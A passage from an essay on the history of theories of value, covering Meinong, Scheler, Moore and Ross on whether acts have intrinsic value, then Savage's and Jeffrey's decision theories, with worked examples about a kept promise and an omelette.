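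Chisholm thought this absurd. There are no people ten feet tall, so the absence of suffering among them would be good and the absence of happiness among them would be bad. The same would go for people eleven and twelve feet tall, and so on, and every possible world would contain infinite good and infinite evil. Chisholm's remedy was to count a state of affairs as good only if it entails something on a list of good things, such as someone's feeling pleasure or acting virtuously. The absence of suffering among ten-foot people would then be neutral. The objection means that joy at one state of affairs and sorrow at its opposite need not go together, but it does not refute Meinong's point about clean water, because actual people suffer when they lose it.

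By 1912 Meinong had changed his mind about where value comes from. He now thought that emotions make people aware of values, much as sensations make them aware of colours, and that a thing has value in this sense "only insofar it merits this interest". An emotion can mislead, as a sensation can in an illusion, so on this view valuing can be mistaken. Meinong admitted that emotions are less reliable than sensations, because bias affects them more easily.

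Meinong called the proper objects of emotions "dignitatives", with goodness and beauty as his examples. They depend on other objects, as a melody depends on its notes. A person who feels the goodness of a gift to charity grasps something that depends on the gift but is not one more feature alongside the amount and the date. This explains how people can agree on every detail of an act and still disagree about its worth, but it doesn't explain who is right. Meinong thought that an emotion is justified when the matching value judgement is, so he didn't need Brentano's special experience of correctness in feeling. But he also thought that we reach value judgements through emotions, so we still need a way to tell a reliable emotion from a biased one.

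### Values themselves and the things that have them

The claim that values, such as goodness or courage, are abstract is easy to confuse with the claim that the things people value are abstract. Neither implies the other. The number seven may be an abstract object, but a bag of seven apples is not. Similarly, goodness could be abstract even if the good thing is something concrete, such as Mara's drive.

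Meinong held only one of these claims at first. In 1894 he thought that value depends on feelings, though he already treated those feelings as responses to states of affairs. Later he held that dignitatives, such as goodness, are ideal too. Edmund Husserl, another pupil of Brentano's, made the distinction explicit. *The notion of value in Christian von Ehrenfels* quotes him as saying that acts of valuing reveal both the objects that have value and "the values as such". The popular definition, which treats *actions* as abstract objects, depends on the claim that the things people value are abstract, so arguments that goodness is abstract don't support it.

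Max Scheler defended the claim about values without accepting the one about actions. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–16), he compared values with colours. A person can think of red without thinking of any red thing, and can likewise grasp nobility or pleasantness apart from the people and things that have it. Scheler called things that have value "goods", and held that destroying every good would not affect the values themselves. He thought we grasp values through feeling, and that they form a hierarchy, with the pleasant at the bottom, then health and vitality, then beauty, justice and knowledge, and the holy at the top.

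Scheler thought that only the lower values come in divisible amounts. A length of cloth is worth about twice as much as half of it, but half a painting is not worth half as much as the whole. If he is right, a function that adds up worth works much better for cloth than for justice. But the painting may show only that some goods have to be complete to have their value, since two complete paintings could still be worth twice as much as one.

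Scheler held that a person becomes morally good by willing to realise a higher value in preference to a lower one. On his view, the goodness appears "on the back" of this willing and cannot be what the person aims at. Mara wants her friend to reach the hospital, and she is good because she wants that more than her pay. If she drove in order to be a good person, her aim would be her own goodness, and Scheler would call her a Pharisee.

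Nicolai Hartmann developed this idea in his *Ethics* (1926). In the second volume of the English edition, *Moral Values*, he separates "intended values" from "the value of intentions". An honest person intends someone else to learn the truth, and the honesty is a value of that intention. Hartmann was less strict than Scheler and thought people can sometimes aim at moral values directly, as when they try to improve their own characters or bring up a child. This seems right. Someone who knows that she tends to break her promises might keep one partly to become more reliable, and that isn't obviously Pharisaical.

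For the function V, this means that an action can involve at least two values. One is the value of the friend's health, which is part of what Mara intends, and the other is the worth of her willing, which belongs to her act. We cannot calculate the worth of her willing from the value of the friend's health alone, because Nils aims at the same arrival for a reward.

Hartmann also gave a reason to doubt that a single ranking could cover all values. He distinguished how high a value is from how strong it is. Violating a strong value is a grave wrong, while fulfilling a high value is a great merit, and he thought that lower values tend to be stronger. Murder is among the worst things a person can do, but nobody earns much praise for not murdering. Likewise, Meinong's ordinary promise-keeper does nothing remarkable by keeping her word but would do something seriously wrong by breaking it. One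 could still assign a number to each act and omission, but ranking values by height would not give the same order as ranking them by how important they are to respect.

### Acting for the sake of the act

As a sociologist, Max Weber could describe what people believe about value without deciding whether they are right. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he distinguished several kinds of social action. Someone who acts in an instrumentally rational way weighs ends, means and side effects. Someone who acts in a value-rational way does so from a conscious belief that the behaviour has ethical, aesthetic or religious value in itself, whatever its chances of success. Weber's examples include people who do what they believe duty, honour or a religious calling requires.

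Ehrenfels and Meinong could describe such a person as someone who desires that a certain act occur or is glad that it does. Weber adds that the person is indifferent to the act's consequences. He remarked that value-rational conduct always looks irrational to someone who weighs consequences, and more so the more unconditional the person's commitment is. He also thought that real conduct is usually mixed. Mara might decide on principle to keep her promise and then compare routes instrumentally.

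Value-rational Mara aims at keeping her word, not at being the kind of person who keeps it, so she is not the Pharisee whom Scheler criticised. But it is hard to say what counts as success for her. If she gets her friend to the hospital and no doctor is free, she has still done what she set out to do. If her car breaks down on the way, she has not kept her promise to get her friend there, though she may have acted from the same principle and tried just as hard. Whether the arrival is part of her action or only a result of it depends on where the action ends.

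## Moore and Ross on whether acts have intrinsic value, 1903 to 1939

When Mara keeps her promise, her motive and the results may both be good. G. E. Moore and the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross disagreed about whether the act itself can also have value. Moore allowed that it can, and that this value counts toward the total that makes the act right or wrong. In 1930 Ross denied that a right act has any such value, but he partly retracted this in 1939. On his earlier view, the function V is zero for every act considered apart from its motive and results, including the acts people are most strongly obliged to do.

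### Goodness in isolation

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, made goodness the basic concept of ethics and held that it cannot be analysed. By analysing a concept he meant breaking it into simpler ones, as one can break down being a vixen into being a fox and being female. His best-known argument is the "open question argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that if "good" just meant "pleasure", then "pleasure is good" would mean that pleasure is pleasure, and people who say it surely mean more than that. The same goes for other definitions, such as "what we desire to desire". Even if we know that we desire to desire something, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

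The argument is weaker than Moore thought. An analysis can be correct without being obvious, so a question may seem open only because nobody has thought hard enough about the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if the argument defeats every analysis in purely descriptive terms, it leaves room for ones in evaluative terms, such as Brentano's definition of the good as what it is correct to love.

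Instead of an analysis, Moore offered a thought experiment called the isolation test. We imagine that a thing exists entirely by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. This excludes any value the thing has only because of what it leads to. Moore used the test against hedonism, which implies that a world containing only pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities, a conclusion he found absurd.

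In "The Conception of Intrinsic Value" (1922), Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of how it is related to anything else. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, quotes a second preface to *Principia Ethica* in which Moore says this dependence is what he is "really anxious to say" about goodness. Moore's condition is stricter than the common view that a thing has its value in virtue of its non-evaluative features, because those features can include its circumstances and effects. On Moore's thesis, any two things with the same intrinsic properties have the same intrinsic value.

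Another driver's journey could match Mara's in every intrinsic respect, including the driver's thoughts, even if he only seems to remember making a promise. Whether he really made one depends on how the drive is related to an earlier conversation. On this view, the two drives therefore have the same intrinsic value, and hers cannot be intrinsically better because she really did promise. A follower of Moore can still say that something is better in Mara's case, but it has to be the larger whole made up of the promise and the drive that fulfils it. Hurka's *value theory* describes a looser usage, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness can depend on its relations, and argues that the choice between the two usages makes no difference of substance, because any claim made in one can be restated in the other. The choice does affect whether the function V is applied to the drive or to the larger whole.

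### Wholes worth more than their parts

Moore's theory of wholes explains how a promise and a drive could be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argues that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He calls such a whole "organic", and later philosophers speak of organic unities. His example is awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone has little value too, since people are aware of dull things all the time and little good comes of it. But awareness of something beautiful has great value.

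Suppose, for illustration, that the unseen painting is worth 1, awareness as such is worth 1, and seeing the painting is worth 10. The parts add up to 2, so 8 units are left over. In general, for a whole w with parts p and q,

V(w) = V(p) + V(q) + E

where E is the extra that comes from their being together. It is 8 here, and it can be negative, because Moore thought that two bad things can make a whole much worse than their sum.

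Moore holds that a part keeps exactly the value it would have had alone, so the painting does not gain the 8 units when someone looks at it. To infer that the part is valuable because the whole is would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are. A part also differs from a means. Mara needs petrol to keep her promise, but she might not have needed it if the laws of nature had been different. Whatever the laws were, she would still have to have made the promise in order to keep it. The petrol is a means to the good and the earlier promise is part of it, although neither need be worth anything by itself.

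### Moore's definition of right action

For Moore, a right act is one whose own intrinsic value, taken together with that of its consequences, is at least as great as the total for anything else the agent could have done. If C(a) stands for the consequences of a, then a is right when

V(a and C(a)) ≥ V(b and C(b)) for every alternative b.

The formula assigns a single value to the act and its consequences together because they might form an organic unity, in which case adding V(a) to V(C(a)) would give the wrong total. An act could be right solely because it is good in itself or solely because of its results.

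Moore's view implies that an act's own value never settles whether it is right, since bad enough results can outweigh it. It also implies that nobody can be certain that any act is right, since consequences go on indefinitely. Ross accepted that uncertainty, but he would dispute two other implications: that one extra unit of good is enough to make one act obligatory and another wrong, and that who receives the good makes no difference unless it changes the amount.

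In *Principia Ethica* Moore defined a "right" act as one that produces the most good. This definition seems poor by his own open question test, because a person can understand that an act would have the best results and still wonder whether it is right. In *Ethics* (1912) he claimed instead that producing the most good is what makes right acts right, whatever the word "right" means. Ross thought this claim more plausible. He called the theory "ideal utilitarianism". It is utilitarian because it requires people to produce as much good as possible, and the word "ideal" distinguishes it from the older theories that counted only pleasure as good.

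### What Ross thought an act is

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, agreed with Moore that goodness is indefinable and that pleasure is only one of several goods. His own list of goods was virtue, knowledge, pleasure (with some restrictions) and the distribution of happiness in proportion to virtue. But he rejected Moore's view that goodness determines what is right.

Ross distinguished an act, the thing done, from an action, the doing of it from a certain motive. Acts are right or wrong, while actions are morally good or bad. He reasoned that people can be obliged to do only what they can do, and that they cannot produce a motive at will. Mara can decide to drive her friend, but she cannot decide to be moved by loyalty. So her duty is to drive, and driving fulfils it whatever her motive. Nils, who drives in the hope of a reward, also does a right act, though his action has little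 or no moral goodness.

An act can be correctly described in many ways, but Ross thought that only some of the descriptions explain why it is right. In his example, he has promised to return a friend's book, and he packs and posts it. In doing so he gives the post office some work and also puts the book back in his friend's hands. His act is right only as returning the book to his friend, because he promised that his friend would have it. The friend's receiving the book is therefore part of the act, and Ross accepted the "curious" result that he has done his duty if he packs the book carelessly and it arrives, but not if he packs it carefully and a postman steals it. He would deserve more praise in the second case, but he would also have to send another copy. By the same reasoning, Mara has not yet done her duty if her car breaks down halfway, however hard she tried.

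This let Ross reject the question of which good results make an act right. In Moore's theory, an act is separate from its results and is justified by them. Ross held that keeping a promise is right "in itself, apart from any consequence", but he denied that it is good in itself. He wrote that when a man pays a debt he ought to pay, "this is in itself no addition to the sum of values in the universe".

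The Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph asked incredulously why anyone ought to do something when neither doing it nor its results have any value, and whether such a duty would not be irrational. Joseph was assuming that only value can give a reason to act, which Ross denied. He thought the fact that Mara promised gives her a sufficient reason.

### 1,000 units against 1,001

Ross's alternative to Moore is a list of prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. The list also includes making up for wrongs, returning services, relieving distress and not injuring people. When these duties conflict, a person has to judge which is more pressing, and Ross offered no formula for doing so. He compared the duties to forces on a body, which gravity still pulls one way even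 when the body moves another.

Ross argued for the list with a numerical example. Keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. Moore's theory implies that one must break the promise. Ross thought hardly anyone would agree, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. He thought the same would hold if the other act benefited A instead of B, because A was promised a particular benefit, not just any benefit.

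Ross assumed here that good comes in definite amounts, though he doubted that anyone could measure them with confidence. That doubt does not affect the example, which requires only that the amounts exist. If the difference in good is small enough, the theory implies a conclusion that most people reject.

Utilitarians reply that other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking one weakens it. Suppose keeping this promise adds 20 units through its effect on trust and breaking it subtracts 30. Keeping it then produces 1,020 units and breaking it 971. Ross answered by raising the benefit to B until it made up for the lost trust. If B would get 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces 1,021, one more than keeping it, so the utilitarian must again say that it should be broken. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together,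 one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping or breaking it would not affect anybody else's trust, but the duty seems to remain.

W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a utilitarian critic, argued that Ross had underestimated the damage to trust, since credit would collapse within months if people came to approve of breaking promises. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross replied that Pickard-Cambridge had confused the effects of breaking one promise with those of general approval of breaking promises. He added that a single flagrant breach could even have the opposite effect, as he thought Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' conviction that states should keep treaties. This seems a good reply to a utilitarian who, like Moore, judges each act by its own results.

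An ideal utilitarian has a better answer, which is to say that keeping a promise is good in itself. Suppose it is worth 50 units, over and above its effects:

| | Keeping the promise | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Ross's original case | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Effects on trust included | 1,020 | 971 |
| Larger benefit to B | 1,020 | 1,021 |
| The same, with keeping the promise worth 50 in itself | 1,070 | 1,021 |

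The right act is again the best one. Raising the benefit to B further doesn't help Ross. Once the benefit is large enough, the theory will require breaking the promise, but Ross also thinks that a large enough benefit justifies breaking it. The utilitarian can set the value of promise-keeping to match whatever difference Ross considers sufficient. Ross's objection therefore depends on his denial that right acts have value. He accepted a prima facie duty to bring about as much good as possible, so if a kept promise were one more good, the duty to keep promises would look like a special case of the duty to produce good.

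The American philosopher Oliver Johnson defended such a view with a case that the reference entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* describes. A man who doesn't believe in an afterlife promises a dying friend that he will have him cremated. After the friend dies, nobody gains any pleasure, knowledge or virtue from the cremation, but the man still seems obliged to arrange it. Johnson could explain this by the goodness of keeping promises. The case is awkward for Ross mainly because he thought that every promise offers someone a source of pleasure or satisfaction. He could drop that claim and still hold that a promise in itself creates a duty.

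But assigning the 50 units to the kept promise has the odd result that Mara can improve the world as often as she likes by promising her friend to blink and then blinking. It is more plausible, and closer to Meinong's classification of acts and omissions, to give a kept promise no value and a broken one minus 50. Breaking the promise in Ross's original case would then produce 951 units, and keeping it would still be best. The utilitarian can therefore agree with Ross that paying a debt adds nothing to the sum of values. Ross also has to deny that failing to pay it subtracts anything, which is harder to believe.

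### Orsi's search for Ross's reasons

In *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, Orsi (2012) asks why Ross denied that acts have intrinsic value, and finds no conclusive grounds in Ross's account of acts, his list of goods or his concept of intrinsic value.

Ross's account of acts seems, if anything, to count against him. In 1930 he held that the result of a right act is part of the act. When Mara relieves someone's pain, the relief is part of her act, so the act contains something good. Orsi admits that this doesn't make the whole act good, just as making a dangerous weapon need not be a dangerous act. But it is then hard to see how doing the act could add nothing to the sum of values.

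By 1939 Ross had changed his mind about what people are obliged to do. On his new view, Mara's duty is to set herself to get her friend to the hospital, whether or not she succeeds, and the friend's arrival is no longer part of the act. Setting oneself to do something is a mental activity, and Ross thought that only states of mind, or relations between them, have intrinsic value. Acts were now the kind of thing that could have intrinsic value, so he still had to explain why they don't.

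Ross might say that a helpful act is valuable only because relief is, and so has no value for its own sake. Orsi, using an argument from Hurka, replies that this doesn't follow. Benevolence would be worthless if other people's happiness were worthless, yet it can be good for its own sake as a way of caring about happiness. Ross himself counted virtue as an intrinsic good and thought that people admire kindness partly because they believe pleasure is good, so he couldn't object to one value depending on another.

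Ross's remaining support is his 1939 report that he "can find no goodness in" a kept promise considered apart from its results and motives. Orsi finds it puzzling that Ross stopped there, since elsewhere Ross tested such claims by comparing two imaginary worlds. Orsi compares a world where violent people cause a certain amount of pain with one where natural events cause the same amount. We know nothing about the motives for the violence, and it benefits nobody. The second world seems better, although the two are equal by Ross's list of goods.

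Ross could answer that violent people must at least be indifferent to their victims' pain, which is a bad state of mind. Orsi replies that if the indifference is part of the act, the act is bad, and if it is part of the motive, we are supposed to leave it out of the example. The second half of this reply is less secure than the first, because a reader who learns that someone hurt people on purpose will form some view of that person's mind and may be unable to set it aside when comparing the worlds.

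In another of Orsi's comparisons, people in both worlds act out of respect for what they take to be God's demands, but in one they keep their promises and in the other they break them. God makes up for the disappointment, so both worlds are equally happy, yet the first still seems better. This avoids the problem of hidden motives, but the first world would also seem better if breaking promises were bad and keeping them were neutral, so the comparison does not show that right acts are good. To argue that acts can have positive value, Orsi gives the example of someone who risks her life to save others because she wants to be in the next day's headlines. Orsi thinks her act is admirable even though her motive isn't. Perhaps it is, but someone who admires it may really be admiring her courage.

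Ross's concept of intrinsic value doesn't support his denial that acts have it, either. In 1930 he thought that goodness and rightness were both simple, indefinable properties, and that an act is right because of its own nature. Nothing in the concept of goodness prevents an act from being good for the same reason.

### Every right act produces some good

In *Foundations of Ethics* Ross distinguished two kinds of goodness. Virtue, knowledge and creative work are worthy of admiration. Other people's innocent pleasures are not admirable, but it is fitting for an observer to be satisfied that they exist. Ross thought that to be good in this second way is just to be a fitting object of satisfaction, which brought him close to Brentano. He recognised that it is also fitting to be satisfied when someone keeps a promise, repairs a wrong or returns a service. Orsi follows Ross in calling these "situational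 goods", because they involve a relation between people and do not belong to any one of them.

So by 1939 Ross believed that every successful right act produces some good after all. If Mara keeps her promise, it is good that the promise has been kept. Strictly speaking, the good thing is a result of her act or a fact about it, not the act itself (Ross held in general that goodness belongs to facts). But the utilitarian needs only that keeping the promise always brings the good about.

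Ross tried to block this by reversing the explanation. The utilitarian thinks keeping a promise is right because a kept promise is good. Ross thought we regard a kept promise as good only because we already think people ought to keep their promises. If he is right, the goodness of a kept promise cannot be what makes keeping it right, because that goodness depends on the rightness.

Orsi objects that Ross describes the order in which people think, which may not be the order in which one fact explains another. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever, though the infection explains the fever. Ross might reply that a good person's motives ought to match the real reasons. But a good person keeps a promise because she promised, and both sides start from the fact that she promised. Ross holds that this fact makes the act right, while the utilitarian holds that it makes the result good. Ross's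 explanation goes no deeper, since he doesn't explain why keeping promises is right any more than the utilitarian explains why kept promises are good. He also accepted one situational good, happiness in proportion to virtue, whose value explains a duty, so he couldn't rule out on principle that the value of kept promises explains the duty to keep them.

Ross had also complained that ideal utilitarianism ignores the "highly personal character of duty". Mara owes the drive to her friend, while a good state of the world is everyone's concern. The utilitarian can answer that a kept promise is good because of the relation between these two people. Ross could perhaps limit who has reason to be satisfied by the kept promise, as he did with pleasure, which he thought was a fitting object of satisfaction for others but not for the person who feels it. Orsi points out that this doesn't work for promises,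 because the restriction would leave out Mara's friend, whose resentment is entirely fitting if Mara fails to turn up.

A. C. Ewing, a Cambridge philosopher who took the utilitarian side in this debate, saw no need to explain why acts have value. He thought a lie has a special evil simply because it is a lie, and that this can help explain why lying is wrong without arguing in a circle. Joseph had tried to explain the value of acts, arguing that an act is good because it follows a rule that belongs to a good way of life. Ross answered that a good whole may have parts that aren't good, as Moore's theory of organic unities also implies. Orsi sides with Ewing and recommends relying on examples.

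### A reply for Ross

Ross's best reply seems to be to accept that kept promises are good and then ask which ones. Some of Pickard-Cambridge's examples help to answer that question, although he meant them as objections. In one, a vicar asks a parishioner, who promises to do so, to send his piano to the parish hall on Thursday. The vicar wanted it for a concert, which is then cancelled. Ross thought that the duty lapses, because both men took it for granted that the piano would be of some use. If the parishioner sends it anyway, he does exactly what he said he would do, but there is nothing good about sending a piano to an empty hall, so the good disappears along with the duty.

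Similarly, if Mara's friend rings on Monday night to say that a sister will drive instead, Mara is no longer obliged to go, and turning up on Tuesday would not add the value of a kept promise. So the utilitarian has to say that it is good when people do what they are still *bound* to do, not just what they said they would do, and "bound" is a word about duty. On Ross's account, the call matters because the promise gave the friend a claim on Mara, and people can give up their claims. If a kept promise is instead good in the way that knowledge is, it is less clear why one person should be able to cancel that good by giving permission.

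The utilitarian can try to say which promises are good to keep without mentioning duty. Keeping a promise might be good only when the other person still wants it kept and the assumptions behind it still hold. Pleasure shows that some goods depend on what a person wants, since a surprise party does not please someone who would rather be alone. The duty and the good would then lapse under the same conditions, so their lapsing together would not show which explains the other. But the conditions were chosen to fit our judgements about when promises bind, so we seem to be using the duty to decide what counts as good.

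This gives Ross some support on which comes first, but it doesn't prove him right. It also doesn't support his earlier claim that a kept promise has no value at all. He would also need to qualify his duty to produce as much good as possible. If the goodness of a kept promise comes from the duty to keep it, Mara can't add that goodness to the case for driving without counting the promise twice. Orsi notes that Ross could have questioned the principle itself, since someone may think kept promises are good but that the proper response is to respect them by keeping one's own, not to bring about as many as possible.

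## Value as a function on propositions, 1954 to 2001

Ross compared 1,000 units of good with 1,001 without saying what a unit was. From the 1950s onwards, two groups of writers tried to make amounts of value exact. Decision theorists asked which numbers could represent the preferences of a consistent person who is uncertain about outcomes. Philosophers working on the logic of value left uncertainty aside and asked how the intrinsic value of a complicated state of affairs depends on the values of simpler ones. Both groups treated value as a function, as in the popular definition, but they disagreed about what the function applies to.

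### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, introduced his theory with a decision in a kitchen. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and will go to waste if it doesn't go into the omelette. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, called this the only example in the book that made Bayesian decision theory respectable. (Bayesians hold that people should choose in the light of their own degrees of belief.)

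In Savage's terms, a state of the world is a description that leaves out nothing relevant, so this example has two states, a good egg and a rotten one. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl assigns a six-egg omelette to the good egg, and no omelette and five wasted eggs to the rotten one. Savage thus uses a function to define an act before anyone has given the act any worth.

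He then needs a second function, called utility, which gives a number to each consequence. Savage listed the consequences without any numbers, so the ones in brackets are only for illustration:

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette (100) | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (95) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (75) |
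| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (70) | Five-egg omelette (80) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by how probable the cook thinks each state is. If the cook is 90% confident that the egg is good, the results are:

- Bowl: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Saucer: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93
- Throw away: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71

The saucer gets the higher number, but the bowl does if the cook's confidence rises above 93.75%. An act's number therefore depends on the person's beliefs as well as on what the act would bring about, so two cooks with the same tastes and the same egg can correctly give the same act different numbers.

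### What the numbers mean

Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, rather than assuming that people have probabilities and utilities in their heads. Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that he worked from these preferences towards a representation theorem. The theorem shows that if the preferences satisfy certain postulates, there are probabilities and utilities for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

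The utilities come from preferences among gambles. We can choose any two consequences the cook does not rank equally and give them any two numbers, as long as the better one gets the higher number. Here the six-egg omelette gets 100 and no omelette gets 0. We offer the cook a choice between a five-egg omelette for certain and a gamble that yields either a six-egg omelette or none. Savage proved that there is exactly one probability of getting the six-egg omelette at which the cook will be indifferent. If it is 80%, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 80.

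Because the first two numbers are arbitrary, many scales represent the same preferences. If we halve every utility and subtract 30, the bowl gets 15, the saucer 16.5 and throwing the egg away 5.5, in the same order as before. In general, if U represents someone's preferences, so does

U′ = ρU + σ

for any positive number ρ and any number σ, and Savage proved that no other utility function does. The scales agree about the ratios of differences. On the first scale, having a sixth egg in an omelette with a saucer to wash adds 20, and not having to wash the saucer adds 5. On the second scale these become 10 and 2.5, so the sixth egg still makes four times as much difference. Temperature works in the same way. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

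Such a scale has no fixed zero. Subtracting 94 from the original utilities gives all three acts a negative score without changing what the cook would do. Savage's numbers therefore can't support Academic.ru's claim that an action of low enough value is "bad".

The postulates also assume that a person can rank everything. Savage assumed that if someone does not prefer *f* to *g*, and does not prefer *g* to *h*, then she does not prefer *f* to *h*. Suppose Mara has no preference between keeping her promise and giving £100 to charity. Savage thought that if she regards them as equivalent, an arbitrarily small bonus should make her prefer one to the other. But she may be just as undecided between the promise and giving £101. She then prefers neither £101 to the promise nor the promise to £100, so by Savage's assumption she should not prefer giving £101 to giving £100, yet she does. Savage's theory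 cannot represent this kind of indecision, which differs from regarding two options as equally good.

It has no place for Kant's dignity either. Suppose Mara would rather have £1,000 than nothing, and would rather have nothing than break her promise. The theorem about gambles then implies that she ranks some gamble between breaking the promise and getting £1,000 equal to getting nothing. She would therefore accept a smaller risk of breaking it for the money. If she would refuse the money however small the risk, no utility function can represent her preferences. Savage was happy to rule out infinite values. He thought the common claim that death is infinitely bad was plainly false of anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend. A defender of Kant could reply that someone can accept a small risk of a loss without thinking that anything would make up for the loss if it happened. That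 seems right, but the reply gives up on describing dignity in Savage's terms.

### Writing the promise into the consequences

Savage held that there is no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state. Suppose Mara can either drive her friend to hospital or call an ambulance, and the only consequence she lists is whether the friend arrives. If both vehicles are certain to get there, driving and calling count as the same act. If Mara's car has a 5% chance of breaking down and the ambulance has none, calling is better. With 90 for arriving and 0 for not arriving, driving scores 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 and calling scores 90, and her promise changes neither score.

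To make the promise count, we must write it into the consequences. Perhaps arriving with Mara, as promised, is worth 100, and arriving by ambulance after a broken promise is worth 90. Driving then scores 95 and beats calling. Savage's definition allows this, since his examples of what a consequence might involve include the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. Anything a person cares about has to go into the consequences, or the theory will imply that she is indifferent to it.

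This removes the distinction between an act and its results, on which the dispute between Moore and Ross depended. For Savage, having kept the promise is simply one of the results, so his theory cannot tell us whether its 10 extra units belong to the act or to something the act brings about. (Philosophers later used the same device to represent whole moral theories as rankings of outcomes.)

It is also hard to know when the list of consequences is complete. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes, extends the omelette example with questions about whether there is enough detergent, who will do the washing-up and whether a roommate is cranky. Savage dealt with some additions easily. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, there are four states instead of two. If one decision leads to another, the person can choose a whole plan, such as driving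 and phoning for an ambulance if the car breaks down. But he called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way. People have to work with a "small world" that leaves most things out, and he admitted he could not give general rules for choosing one.

The richer consequences cause a more technical problem. Savage's postulates involve comparing acts that have the same consequence in every state. Such an act is easy to imagine when the consequence is a five-egg omelette. But if the consequence is "Mara drives her friend all the way there, as promised", the act would have to produce it even in the state where the car breaks down halfway, which is impossible. The more a consequence includes about how it came about, the more often the theory relies on preferences about acts that nobody could perform.

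### Jeffrey's propositions

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating acts, states and consequences all as propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as the proposition that Mara drives. Jeffrey did not need to attach a consequence to a state in which it could not happen, because an impossible combination is a proposition with no chance of being true, and his theory gives it no value.

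In *Decision*, a later chapter, Jeffrey described the theory as an account of preference as conditional expected utility. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways A could be true, then

des(A) = P(w₁ | A) × des(w₁) + P(w₂ | A) × des(w₂) + …

where P(w₁ | A) is the probability of w₁ given A. Suppose that if Mara drives, there is a 60% chance that her friend arrives on time, a 20% chance that he arrives late, and a 20% chance that he doesn't arrive. If these outcomes have desirabilities of 80, 20 and −40, the desirability of her driving is 48 + 4 − 8 = 44.

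The same rule gives the desirability of a disjunction, a proposition of the form "A or B". If A and B cannot both be true,

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Once Mara is certain to drive, the desirability of her friend arriving either on time or late is (0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 65. Because this is a weighted average, a disjunction of two goods is never better than the better of them. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Hearing only that the friend arrived is better than hearing that he was late and worse than hearing that he was on time.

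Jeffrey's theory also allows a natural choice of zero. A proposition that is certain to be true brings no news, so we can give it a desirability of 0. In the example, this means subtracting 44 from everything. Arriving on time is now worth 36, arriving late −24 and not arriving −84. A proposition is good, on this scale, if learning it would be better than learning nothing. For any proposition A that is neither certain nor impossible,

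P(A) × des(A) + P(not-A) × des(not-A) = 0

so if A is good, not-A must be bad. Not arriving on time, for instance, is worth −54. Meinong's definition of the good had the same result, which led to Chisholm's objection about people ten feet tall. Jeffrey's version is more plausible, since everyone is already almost certain that no such people are suffering, and the news that they aren't is worth almost nothing. It also fits Meinong's remark about clean water. If Mara is 99% sure that her tap water will be clean tomorrow, and its being clean has a desirability of 1, then its not being clean has a desirability of −99.

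But the fact that an act would be good news is not always a reason to do it. Imagine that a calm temperament makes people likely to keep promises and also protects their hearts. Learning that Mara will keep her promise would then be good news about her heart. This makes keeping the promise more desirable in Jeffrey's theory, even though keeping it does her heart no good. Jeffrey recognised this difficulty, which philosophers discuss as "Newcomb problems", and tried to solve it by considering how the agent's probabilities change. Savage's theory handles such cases more simply, because it treats the condition of Mara's heart as part of the state of the world, whose probability doesn't depend on which act she chooses.

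Jeffrey's theory comes closer than Savage's to the popular definition of ethical value. It represents an action by a proposition, which philosophers usually take to be an abstract object, and assigns that proposition a number. However, the number reflects one person's preferences and beliefs, so a man who enjoys cruelty can consistently assign the highest desirabilities to cruel acts.

### The logic of "better"

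Philosophers who studied intrinsic value wanted a theory of what is good regardless of what anyone prefers. According to Tucker's *States of affairs and our connection with the good* (2024), their attempt to build a logic of value peaked with G. H. von Wright in 1963 and Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa in 1966. Many of these writers added the expression "is intrinsically better than" to ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as *p* and *q* stand for sentences. Others assumed a function that assigns a real number to each proposition or state of affairs.

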